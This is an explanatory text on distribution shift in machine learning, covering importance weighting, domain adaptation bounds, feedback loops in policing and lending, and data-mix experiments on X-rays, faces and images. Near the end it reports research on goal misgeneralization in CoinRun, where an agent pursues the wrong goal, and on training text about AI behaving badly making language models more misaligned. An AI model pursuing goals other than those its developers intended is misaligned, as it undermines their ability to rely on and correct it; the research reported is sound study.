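An average is one number, but a learned system has to give an answer for every input. Write x for an input, such as an image, and y for the right answer. Let P(x, y) be the probability of meeting that combination in the training data and Q(x, y) its probability in the operating environment. A loss is a score for a single mistake, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The system's *expected error* is its average loss, with each combination counted according to its probability:

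expected error in training = Σ P(x, y) × loss
expected error in use = Σ Q(x, y) × loss

Fitting reduces an estimate of the first sum, and a held-out test measures that sum. Users experience the second. The two sums can differ in several ways, and researchers have named three simple cases.

| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The right answer for each input | More of the driving is at night |
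| Label shift | How common each answer is | What cases with a given answer look like | Influenza is more common in winter, with the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input | Possibly the mix of inputs | One person's spam is a newsletter that another person wants |

Label shift can be hard to notice because the individual cases look no different. Suppose 80% of patients with influenza have both a fever and a cough, as do 10% of other patients. In summer, when 2% of patients have influenza, a patient with both symptoms has a 14% chance of having it. In winter, when 30% of patients have influenza, the chance is 77%. A program trained on summer patients would therefore miss many winter cases, but a doctor who knew the winter rate could correct its probabilities with simple arithmetic.

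Real changes often combine these types. For example, a new strain of influenza might be more common than the last one and also cause different symptoms, in which case correcting for the rate alone would not be enough.

### Weighting the training data

Under covariate shift, a given input has the same average loss in training and in use. Call that loss e(x). The expected error in use is then Σ Q(x) × e(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x) gives:

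expected error in use = Σ P(x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × e(x)

This is an average over the training distribution in which each case has weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). An engineer can therefore estimate the error in use by counting each case in data from the training distribution w(x) times, and can fit the system by multiplying each example's mismatch by its weight. This method is called *importance weighting*. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) applied it to fitting statistical models.

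For the detector, day images make up 90% of the company's collection and 50% of the city's driving, so their weight is 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. Night images have a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. On the company's 1,000 test images, the detector made 18 errors by day and 20 at night. With these weights, the errors count as 18 × 5/9 + 20 × 5 = 110 in 1,000, or 11%, which is the city's true rate.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends mostly on 100 night images. A standard formula for the effective sample size of weighted data is n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here it gives 360. The formula assumes that results vary equally for every kind of case, but night results vary more than day results, so the weighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 240 random city images. Its margin is ±4 points, against ±2 for 1,000 random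 city images, which is still much better than the 7.2-point error without the correction.

The loss of precision grows quickly as night images become rarer:

| Night images in 1,000 | Weight of a day image | Weight of a night image | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 5 | 360 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 50 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 500 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | undefined | none |

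In the last row the weight would be 0.5 divided by zero. The detector errs on 2% of day cases, which contributes 1 point to the city's error rate. Without night images, the night rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the city's overall rate could be anywhere from 1% to 51%. Only night images, or an assumption about how night resembles day, can narrow that range.

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) reports a similar result for systems produced by weighted fitting. There is a limit on how much worse such a system can be than the best one for the operating environment, and that limit depends on the number of training examples, the complexity of the system and the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The most common version of this divergence is the logarithm of the average squared weight. In the detector example the average squared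 weight is 2.78, and 1,000/2.78 is again about 360.

All this assumes that the engineer knows the weights. With only two kinds of image, the engineer just needs to find out how much of the city's driving is at night. But images differ in many other ways, and to account for them all the engineer has to estimate the weights from unlabelled images of the city, which adds further error. Weighting also affects large neural networks much less than this theory suggests.

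### When a mismatch does no harm

Sometimes the wrong mix of training data makes no difference to the fitted system. Suppose y is exactly the square of x, and an engineer has examples with x between 0 and 1 but needs predictions for x between 1 and 2. If the engineer fits a quadratic curve, the training examples determine it completely and it is right everywhere. The best straight line for these examples is y = x − 1/6, which is a good approximation in the training range but predicts 1.83 at x = 2, where the right answer is 4.

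The general result holds when the shift is a pure covariate shift, the model can express the true rule, and there is enough data. Tian (2024) explains why in *Lecture 3*. For every input, the true rule has an expected loss at least as low as any other rule's, so it has the lowest average loss under any mix of inputs. With a linear model of this kind, the extra error in use shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the training set size n grows, without any weighting.

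A model that cannot express the true rule, like the linear income models, can only approximate it, and the mix of inputs in the training data determines where the approximation is accurate. Using the most flexible model available does not reliably solve this problem, even though that model is the most likely to be able to express the true rule. The quadratic curve extrapolated correctly because it had so little freedom. A model that could take any shape might match the square perfectly from 0 to 1 and then take any values at all beyond that range. "Enough data" therefore means enough to determine the rule for the inputs that occur in use, and a highly flexible model may need examples from every region where it will operate.

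### A limit on the error in a new place

These conditions are hard to check, so theorists have looked for guarantees that need fewer of them. The best known comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email is spam, and it covers every rule that a given type of model can express. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is:

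error in use ≤ error in training + ½d + λ

The term ½d measures how much the two sets of inputs differ for this type of model. Any two rules that the model could express disagree with some frequency on training inputs and with some frequency on inputs from the operating environment. The largest difference between those two frequencies, over all pairs of rules, is ½d. Estimating it requires only inputs, not the right answers. In practice, researchers approximate it by training a second program to tell the two sets apart. The more mistakes that program makes, the more alike the sets are.

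The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, summed over the place of training and the place of use, that any single rule of this type could achieve. If one rule works well in both places, λ is small. If none does, we cannot rely on training with data from the first place to produce a good rule for the second.

We can treat the detector as giving one yes-or-no answer per image. Its error in the company's mix is 3.8%. Night images are 10% of that mix and 50% of the city's, so two rules that disagree only at night could disagree up to 40 percentage points more often in the city. The limit on the city's error is then 43.8% plus λ, while the true error there is 11%. The guarantee holds, but it is too loose to help the city decide whether to buy the detector. A high limit also doesn't prove that a system will fail.

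λ is the greater difficulty because measuring it requires correct answers from the operating environment, which are usually missing. Suppose two people receive exactly the same kinds of email, but everything one considers spam, the other wants to read. The inputs match, so d is zero. A filter trained on the first person's judgements might make no mistakes for that person, but it would then be wrong about every email for the second. Any rule's error rates for the two people add up to 100%, so λ is 100% and the guarantee, though true, puts no useful limit on the error. Nobody could detect this problem from unlabelled email. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that removing all the difference between two sets of inputs may not be enough for a system to adapt.

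Researchers who use the theorem generally assume that λ is small, which means assuming that concept shift is slight. This is plausible for spam, since people mostly agree on what counts as spam. Researchers can check the assumption with even a modest number of labelled examples from the new place. Ben-David and colleagues also worked out how much weight to give such examples when combining them with a larger set from elsewhere. The best weight depends on the size of both sets and on how different the two places are.

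### Equal scores, different behaviour

A small λ means that a good rule for both places exists, but fitting may not find it. Suppose a rival company offers a detector that errs on 3% of day images and 11% of night images. On the first company's test set it makes 27 errors by day and 11 at night, so its error rate there is also 3.8%. In the city, however, its error rate is 7%, while the first detector's is 11%. Separate error rates for day and night would distinguish the two, but another pair of detectors might match on both and differ in snow or with a new type of camera.

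Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many systems that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The team trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Their accuracy was almost identical on ordinary test images but varied far more on artificially degraded images, especially pixelated ones. Systems for detecting diabetic eye disease showed the same pattern on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

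Nothing in those training sets favoured one copy over another, so the behaviour the developers got depended on chance. Ben-David's ½d reflects the same risk in advance, since it is large when two rules agree on the training inputs but disagree in use. To tell such systems apart, a tester has to measure each one under new conditions that matter in use.

### Systems that select their own data

The discussion so far has assumed that the training data and the operating environment are independent. But in lending, hiring and policing, a system's decisions can determine which data it receives next. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank, which never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

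A bank that stops lending to any group whose estimated repayment rate falls below 80% can exclude a reliable group by chance. If the group's true rate is 90% but the bank has made only ten loans to its members, there is a 7% chance that three or more of the ten default. If that happens, the bank stops lending to the group, receives no more data about it and never discovers its mistake. With 100 earlier loans, the chance of this error would be less than one in a thousand, so groups with little history are much more exposed to it. The opposite error corrects itself, because a bank that is too optimistic keeps lending and sees the defaults.

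Police officers find more crime where they patrol, and a program trained on their records may send them back to the same places. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this for Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software, on the city's drug-crime records and compared its choices with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the algorithm concentrated on the neighbourhoods where police had already recorded the most drug crime. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. When the simulation added 20% more recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent patrols, the algorithm predicted an even higher likelihood of crime in those places.

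This was a simulation, not an account of what police did in Oakland, and its estimate of drug use relied on survey answers. The simulation shows what the algorithm would do with those records, but not how strong the effect would be in practice.

Danielle Ensign and colleagues explained the mechanism with a simple model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). In the model, an urn holds red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the neighbourhood of that colour and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

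Suppose a patrol discovers a crime on 10% of visits to the red neighbourhood and 5% of visits to the black one. A sensible split would send two thirds of patrols to red. In the model, red gains patrols both because its crime rate is higher and because it receives a growing share of visits, so its share of patrols approaches 100%. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, it typically holds only about 300 black balls by the time it holds 10,000 red ones.

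When the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a level that depends on luck in the early draws. If the draws start from one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so in one run out of five, more than 90% of patrols end up in one neighbourhood. The police records would seem to justify this, since most of the recorded crime would be there.

Crimes that residents report do not depend on where patrols go. Ensign and colleagues found that including them weakens the feedback but does not remove it. Their remedy resembles importance weighting. When police discover a crime, the model adds a ball only with a probability equal to the other neighbourhood's current share of the urn. Discoveries in heavily patrolled places then count for less, and the split settles at the sensible two thirds.

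The remedy works only while both neighbourhoods still receive some patrols. A bank that refuses a whole group has no loan outcomes from that group to reweight, so it would have to approve some applicants it would otherwise reject. Lee and colleagues tested such a policy on simulated data, lending more readily where predictions were most uncertain. It reduced disparities between groups without lowering the bank's expected returns. They warn, however, that an element of chance could lead a bank to treat two similar applicants differently, which might breach anti-discrimination law.

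## Experiments that change the make-up of the training data

The mathematics shows how an unrepresentative dataset can cause errors, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does and how large the errors are. In the most direct experiments, a researcher trains the same type of system several times and varies only the mix of training data, as Braun and colleagues did with day and night photographs of pedestrians.

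Changing the make-up of the training data gives stronger evidence about causes than comparing finished systems. If a finished diagnostic program makes more mistakes on women, the cause could be too few women in the training data, images that are harder to read or less accurate labels. If the gap changes when the researcher changes only the share of women, the mix is at least part of the cause. Each mix needs several training runs, since any one result depends partly on chance. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that AI researchers mostly study finished models and patch their faults. They recommend varying the training conditions, among other methods, to find out why a behaviour develops.

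### Chest X-rays of men and women

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) used this design in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, with a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained networks to recognize 14 diseases from sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images showed women. Each disease had equal numbers of cases from men and women, so differences in prevalence could not explain the results. They ran the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and confirmed the pattern with two other network designs and a second collection, CheXpert.

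They measured each network by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Networks trained only on men had a consistently lower AUC on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. The average AUC for either sex was significantly lower when that sex made up 25% of the training set than when it made up 50%, but going from 50% to 100% brought no significant further gain. An engineer could therefore replace half of an all-female training set with images of men without significantly lowering the AUC for women.

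Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the losses to anatomical differences that change the images. Breasts are an obvious candidate because their shadow can hide part of the lungs. The 2024 review *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* notes that human radiologists have the same difficulty.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the same two chest X-ray collections, NIH and CheXpert, to test whether the mix of men and women in the training data explains the gap in accuracy between them. Some patients had more than a hundred images in the NIH collection and could dominate the training, so Weng and colleagues took one image per patient. They trained networks with 0%, 50% and 100% women and tested them on equal numbers of men and women. The mix affected accuracy, strongly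 for some diseases, but often did not explain the gap. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the networks did better on men in the NIH collection even when all the training images showed women. In CheXpert they did better on women.

A purely anatomical cause should produce the same gap in both collections. Weng and colleagues also cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts, and the gap remained. They then trained networks for pneumothorax on each collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the networks were trained on, which suggests that the cause is something in the NIH images or their labels.

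Wrong labels are a plausible cause of the performance gap between men and women. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and such software can record "no change from previous" as "no finding" even when the previous scan showed disease. Another plausible cause is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks did worse on patients with a pneumothorax but no drain, and on patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, as one would expect if the networks had learned to treat the drain as a sign of pneumothorax. If drains are more common among the men or the women in a collection, this could produce a performance gap between the sexes.

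Measuring only the AUC may miss part of the problem. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined up to 117 chest X-ray models on five collections. In four of the five, no model had a significant difference in AUC between men and women. But the rate of false alarms differed significantly between the sexes in 93 of 117 models on one collection and 55 of 117 on CheXpert, though in none of 54 on the NIH collection. This can happen because hospitals use a single cut-off score for everyone. If a model gives all women slightly higher scores than men, more healthy women will exceed the cut-off, but the AUC for women will not change. The experiments of Larrazabal and Weng measured only the AUC, so they could not have detected this kind of difference.

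### A formula for a group's error

With a fixed amount of data, adding women means removing men, so these experiments change two things at once. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that separates a group's own examples from the total:

error for group *g* ≈ σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ

n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the total number. The first term is error that only the group's own examples can reduce, and the second is error that examples from any group can reduce. The powers p and q determine how quickly the two terms shrink, and δ is the error that remains however much training data there is.

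Suppose a hospital trains a program on 9,000 X-rays of adults and a smaller number of X-rays of children. The program can learn what a rib looks like from any of the X-rays, but it can learn the proportions of a child's chest only from those of children. Let each group's error, in percent, be 200/√n_g + 200/√n + 2, where n_g is the number of X-rays from that group and n is the total number.

| X-rays of children at the start | Error on children | After 1,000 more children | After 1,000 more adults |
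|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.1% | 10.0% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 10.3% | 8.4% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 6.5% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| 9,000 | 5.6% | 5.5% | 5.6% |

Extra cases from a small group help most when the system has very few of them and cannot learn the same thing from other people's cases. Here, adding a thousand children to the training data reduces the error by 14 percentage points at the start, but by only 0.3 points once the hospital has 5,000. If σ were zero, an X-ray of a child would help no more than an X-ray of an adult.

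Now suppose that the hospital can afford 10,000 X-rays in total and that a tenth of its patients are children.

| Share of children in the training data | Error on children | Error on adults | Error on all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 6.53% |
| 19% | 8.6% | 6.2% | 6.46% |
| 50% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.83% |

Overall error is lowest when the training data include almost twice as many children as a miniature of the population would. Rolf and colleagues proved that, if p is the same for every group, each group's best share of the training data is proportional to (its population share × σ²)^(1/(p+1)). When σ is also the same for every group, any group smaller than average should get at least its population share, and usually more. In this example, closing the gap would raise the overall error by only 0.3 points.

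They fitted the formula to five real datasets and found that the importance of a group's own examples varied widely. In one task, a network judged whether the animal or vehicle in a small picture travels by air or by land. Pictures of vehicles hardly helped it with animals. On the fitted curve, its error on animals falls from about 20% with 500 pictures of animals to about 5% with 10,000. For predictions of income and of who completes an online course, a group's own examples helped little more than examples from other groups. In most of the datasets, the overall error barely changed over a wide range of mixes, while the errors for each group changed considerably, much as in the hospital example.

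The formula is better for explaining results than for setting quotas. Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to choose the mix for a larger collection. On average, the chosen mix gave a lower error for the worst-off genre than either equal or proportional shares. But the recommended share of one genre in a collection of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot.

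More data can do harm, which the formula also doesn't allow for. In a collection of skin images from several studies, one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of harmless lesions. Leaving that study out raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

### When the mix hardly matters

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to predict whether a group's share of the training data will matter. They took networks trained on a random sample of the data and continued the training with 11 mixes for each attribute, in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The data were chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. Accuracy on older patients' X-rays was the same whether or not the further training included any of them. On skin images from one source, accuracy was almost 10% lower if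 the further training had left that source out.

The way a network represents groups internally helped predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. Just before giving its answer, a network reduces each input to a list of numbers. If the lists for two groups overlap almost completely among cases with the same right answer, the network learns to handle one group from examples of the other. Three common assumptions failed to predict which groups would benefit. They were that a group benefits if it was rare in the original training data, if the network did badly on it, or if most of its members have the same right answer.

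Alloula and colleagues trained networks to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. A network trained only on red digits did equally well on green ones, since colour is irrelevant to the task. But a network trained only on digits under five did badly on the rest, because it has to recognize a 7 to classify it as odd.

In medical images, the type of view or procedure separated the lists more than sex or race did. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by view or procedure raised average accuracy across groups by two or three percentage points, while balancing it by sex or race did little. This seems to conflict with the results of Larrazabal and colleagues, but the networks that Alloula and colleagues used had usually been trained on both groups before the experiment began. When they trained networks from scratch, the mix had up to ten times more effect. They warn that others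 could misuse their findings to avoid collecting data on marginalised groups, and that a broad category such as "non-white" may hide groups whose share of the data does matter.

### Balanced faces, unequal accuracy

The best-known evidence against balancing training data as a cure for bias comes from face recognition. A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and declares a match if two lists are similar enough. It can make a false match between photographs of different people or a false non-match between photographs of the same person. Many of these programs do worse on women, and people have often blamed training sets made up mostly of men. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) reports that one widely used set is about 27% female.

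In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer trained 42 networks using two collections of photographs, three training objectives and seven mixes of men and women. The table shows results for their most accurate combination of collection and objective, tested on police photographs of white people. It gives the percentage of true matches that each network found when the threshold allowed one false match in 100,000 comparisons.

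| Women in the training data | True matches found, men | True matches found, women |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5 | 94.9 |
| 25% | 99.2 | 96.5 |
| 50% | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| 75% | 98.6 | 97.6 |
| 100% | 90.9 | 97.7 |

The mix of men and women in the training data matters, since the network missed more than twice as many women's matches after training on men alone as after training on women alone. But equal numbers did not produce equal accuracy. Networks trained on the largest balanced sets were more accurate for men in 22 of 24 comparisons. With the most accurate combination, the gap was smallest on every test set when 75% of the training images showed women, though that mix did not generally give the best accuracy for either sex. (The paper's abstract states the opposite about the gap, but its tables and conclusions both support the result given here.)

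Kevin Bowyer's group at the University of Notre Dame then looked for causes in the photographs. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that women's photographs show less of the face, partly because hair more often covers the ears and cheeks and partly because women's faces differ in size and shape. They masked the outer part of every image and paired each photograph of a woman with one of a man that showed nearly the same area of face. In the police photographs, women's false non-match rate was then equal to or slightly lower than men's, even though the program was trained mostly on men. In a collection of Asian celebrities, the gap narrowed but did not close. Women's rate fell further when the photographs being compared showed similar make-up.

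False matches remained more common among women. The researchers suggest that two women's faces are on average more alike than two men's. This is harder to establish, because a program learns its measure of similarity from photographs. Still, the difference also appeared in the police photographs with a program trained on equal numbers of men and women.

Brightness is another possible cause. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, found that false matches can be twice as common when both photographs are too dark or too bright. Photographs of Black people were more often too dark, and those of white people too bright. But large gaps remained among pairs of medium brightness. The table gives false matches per 10,000 comparisons for two programs, including ArcFace, a widely used research program.

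| Both photographs in the middle range | ArcFace | Commercial program |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| White women | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Black men | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Black women | 32.7 | 2.6 |

Both programs make more false matches among women than among men of the same race, which fits the idea that something in the photographs or faces contributes to the difference. But ArcFace makes more false matches among Black people, while the commercial program makes more among white people. Both programs compared the same photographs, so this reversal must come from how their makers built or trained them.

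A program trained on few Black faces can still be good at telling Black people apart. In *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019) studied a program trained on at least five white people for every Black person. It separated matching from non-matching pairs at least as well for Black people as for white people. But at any one threshold, Black people had more false matches and fewer false non-matches, because their similarity scores were higher for both matching and non-matching pairs. Using a single threshold for everyone also produced unequal errors in the X-ray models.

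### The coin at the end of the level

The mix of training data also affects flaws unrelated to demographic groups. In an early demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program, called an agent, to play the simple video game CoinRun. The agent started each level on the left and had to avoid enemies and obstacles. It was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but applies them to the wrong goal.

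Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so position was an accidental cue. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents and varied how often the coin moved. Placing it at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. In a similar maze game, where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the area in which the cheese could appear was quite large.

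A 2% share of counterexamples was enough to help in CoinRun, but a 25% share of women was still too small in the X-ray experiment. One likely reason is that the CoinRun agent could already reach a coin anywhere and needed only enough counterexamples to rule out "go right", while a network that has to learn to read a different kind of image needs more examples.

Later studies repeated and refined the coin experiment. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level also collected coins in other places. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected a randomly placed coin in 59% of levels and a simple baseline did so in 55.5%, so the agent probably got most of its coins by bumping into them on the way past. An agent trained with a different method did learn to go for the coin. It practised in the new levels without reward,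 so the method requires access to the new conditions, though not to the right answers.

### Language models

Such experiments are expensive with language models, because each mix of data can require training a new model from scratch. Researchers therefore use models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes very small models as a cheap way to test changes to the training text. It compared two collections of text and found that both mention men more than women, and that the models trained on them are also skewed toward men.

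*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied the share of English in the training data from 0% to 100%, using models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters trained on 30 languages. One set of runs kept the total amount of text fixed, so more English meant less text in other languages. Another kept the amount of non-English text fixed and added English to it. Comparing the two separates the effect of a language's share from the effect of its amount. More English did not make the models worse at other languages, as long as those languages had enough text of their own. The same small share may therefore be enough in a very large collection but too little in a small one.

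The subject matter of the text can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding artificial documents about AI behaving badly made the models behave worse in tests. Adding documents about AI behaving well reduced their score for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with their developers' intentions) from 45% to 9%. The kind of further training that developers use to turn a model into a product weakened these effects but did not remove them.

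### Products with secret training data

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the training data. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial product, and they often do not know what its training data contains. They can measure a gap between groups, but too few examples, wrong labels, poor photographs and a badly chosen cut-off can all produce the same gap. Finding out whether a different mix of data would have narrowed it would require retraining the product.

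Outsiders also cannot assume that an experimental result applies to a product. In the work of Alloula and colleagues, the effect of the data mix depended on the attribute, and in the face recognition experiments it depended on the training objective. The effect also depends on what a network learned before the experiment, which even a company that builds its product on another company's model may not know. The developer of the original model could run the comparison on smaller versions of that model and publish the results without releasing the data.

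## Tests of trained models on data from other places

A buyer who cannot retrain a product can still run it on local cases and count its mistakes. If none of the training data came from that place or period, this is called *external validation*. The city in the detector example could have annotated 1,000 of its own images and found an error rate of about 11% before buying, even if nobody there suspected that darkness was the problem.

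External validation can measure a drop in accuracy but doesn't explain it. The training data may lack cases that are common in the new place, but the new cases may also be harder for any system, the annotators there may follow different rules, or the developers may have tuned the system to its original test set. Training a second system on local data and comparing the two helps narrow down the cause. If the second system does well, the local cases are not too hard for the method, and the first system's training data lacked something. That could still be examples of how local annotators label images rather than of what local streets look like.

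### Photographs from other collections

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) made this comparison with six collections of photographs used in object recognition research. For each collection, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier on 500 of its photographs with a car and 2,000 without, then tested it on all six collections. The scores below are average precision, which is 100 if a classifier ranks every photograph of a car above all the others. Random ranking would score about 5.

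| Test photographs | Classifier trained on the same collection | Average of classifiers trained on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 10.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 28.5 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 29.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 39.4 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 34.1 |

The two scores in each row come from the same test photographs, so their difficulty cannot explain the difference. The training sets were also the same size. On average, training on a different collection roughly halved the score, from 53.4 to 27.5.

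Comparing a classifier's score on test data from the collection it was trained on with its scores on other collections can be misleading. A classifier trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7 on ImageNet's test photographs and an average of 33.9 on the other collections. The average was higher only because two of those collections were easy. On one of them, Caltech-101, the ImageNet classifier scored 77, while a classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored almost 100.

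Torralba and Efros suspected several causes. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and the cars in LabelMe were often partly hidden. Annotators may also have understood the categories differently. Torralba and Efros also suspected the photographs without cars, since a classifier learns to tell cars only from the other things in its own collection. To check this, they tested each classifier on cars from its own collection and images without cars from all six. Performance fell by about 20% for three of the most popular collections.

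They also trained a program to guess which of 12 collections a photograph came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three much larger collections of internet images, whose makers had wanted variety. A modern network was right 84.7% of the time, against 33% by chance. When they instead drew several sets at random from one collection and treated each set as a separate collection, the network could do little except memorise individual images. The real collections therefore differ in ways that a network can learn.

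Such differences make a large error in a new place possible but not certain, according to the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues. A network could recognise a collection by its typical colours or image quality and still find cars equally well in all of them. Direct tests of performance are better evidence. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) found that the performance gap between collections stayed almost as large when researchers replaced the older image features with ones from a neural network.

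### ImageNet rebuilt by the original recipe

The collections in these tests had different makers and different aims, but Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to build a new test set the same way ImageNet was built. ImageNet's makers had gathered candidate pictures from the internet for each of 1,000 categories and paid online workers to select those that matched the category. Recht and colleagues took new pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and gave workers nearly the same task. Their new test set had 10,000 pictures, ten for each category.

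Existing models lost about 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new test pictures. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 pictures, chance could account for only about one point of the drop. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, which is evidence that the drop did not come from researchers spending years choosing methods that happened to suit the original test pictures. If it had, the newest models should have lost the most, because they were the product of the most tuning.

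Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. They had tried to prevent this by matching the old and new pictures on selection frequency, the share of workers who picked a picture as a correct example. To see how much selection frequency mattered, they built two more test sets from the same candidates.

| How they chose the new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, points |
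|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 |
| At least 70% of workers had picked them | 85% | −3.2 |
| The ten most often picked in each category | 93% | +2.1 |

All three sets had correct labels and came from the same website, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points across them. That is about equal to the full range of scores among the neural networks tested, excluding the early network AlexNet and some models tuned to match it.

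Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching itself had a flaw. Ten or so workers give only a rough measure of how clear a picture is. Suppose that 90% of workers would pick a clear picture and 60% would pick an unclear one. Suppose also that 80% of ImageNet's pictures are clear, because they have already been filtered, but only 20% of the raw candidates from Flickr are. If eight out of ten workers picked a picture, the chance that it is clear is 86% if it comes from ImageNet but 29% if it comes from Flickr, because most Flickr pictures with that score are unclear ones that scored high by chance. Matching the two sources on their scores therefore puts harder pictures in the new test set.

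Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 new workers per picture. The average selection frequency was 85% for the original pictures and 81% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they could not explain 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop. Most of the drop was therefore due to a harder test, and little of it is evidence that ImageNet's training pictures were unrepresentative.

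The drop is still a warning about accuracy figures. In a parallel test with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, Recht and colleagues found that people classified the new pictures that models most often got wrong about as accurately as the old ones. A change that people barely notice can therefore lower a model's accuracy by several percentage points.

### Household objects and income

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday objects in 264 homes across 54 countries. It also records each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues used it to test the image-recognition services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, along with a research network trained on public data. Each system gave its five best guesses for a photograph, and human judges decided whether any of them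 was right.

All six systems did better on objects from richer homes. Their accuracy was about 10% lower in homes with incomes under $50 a month than in homes with incomes over $3,500 a month. It was at least 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six labeled a bar of soap in a Nepalese home as some kind of food.

DeVries and colleagues offer two explanations that concern training data. They mapped the photographs whose locations they could find in ImageNet and two other popular collections, and found far too few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. The makers of such collections also usually use English search terms to find images, and searching for "wedding" in Hindi brings up quite different pictures from searching for it in English.

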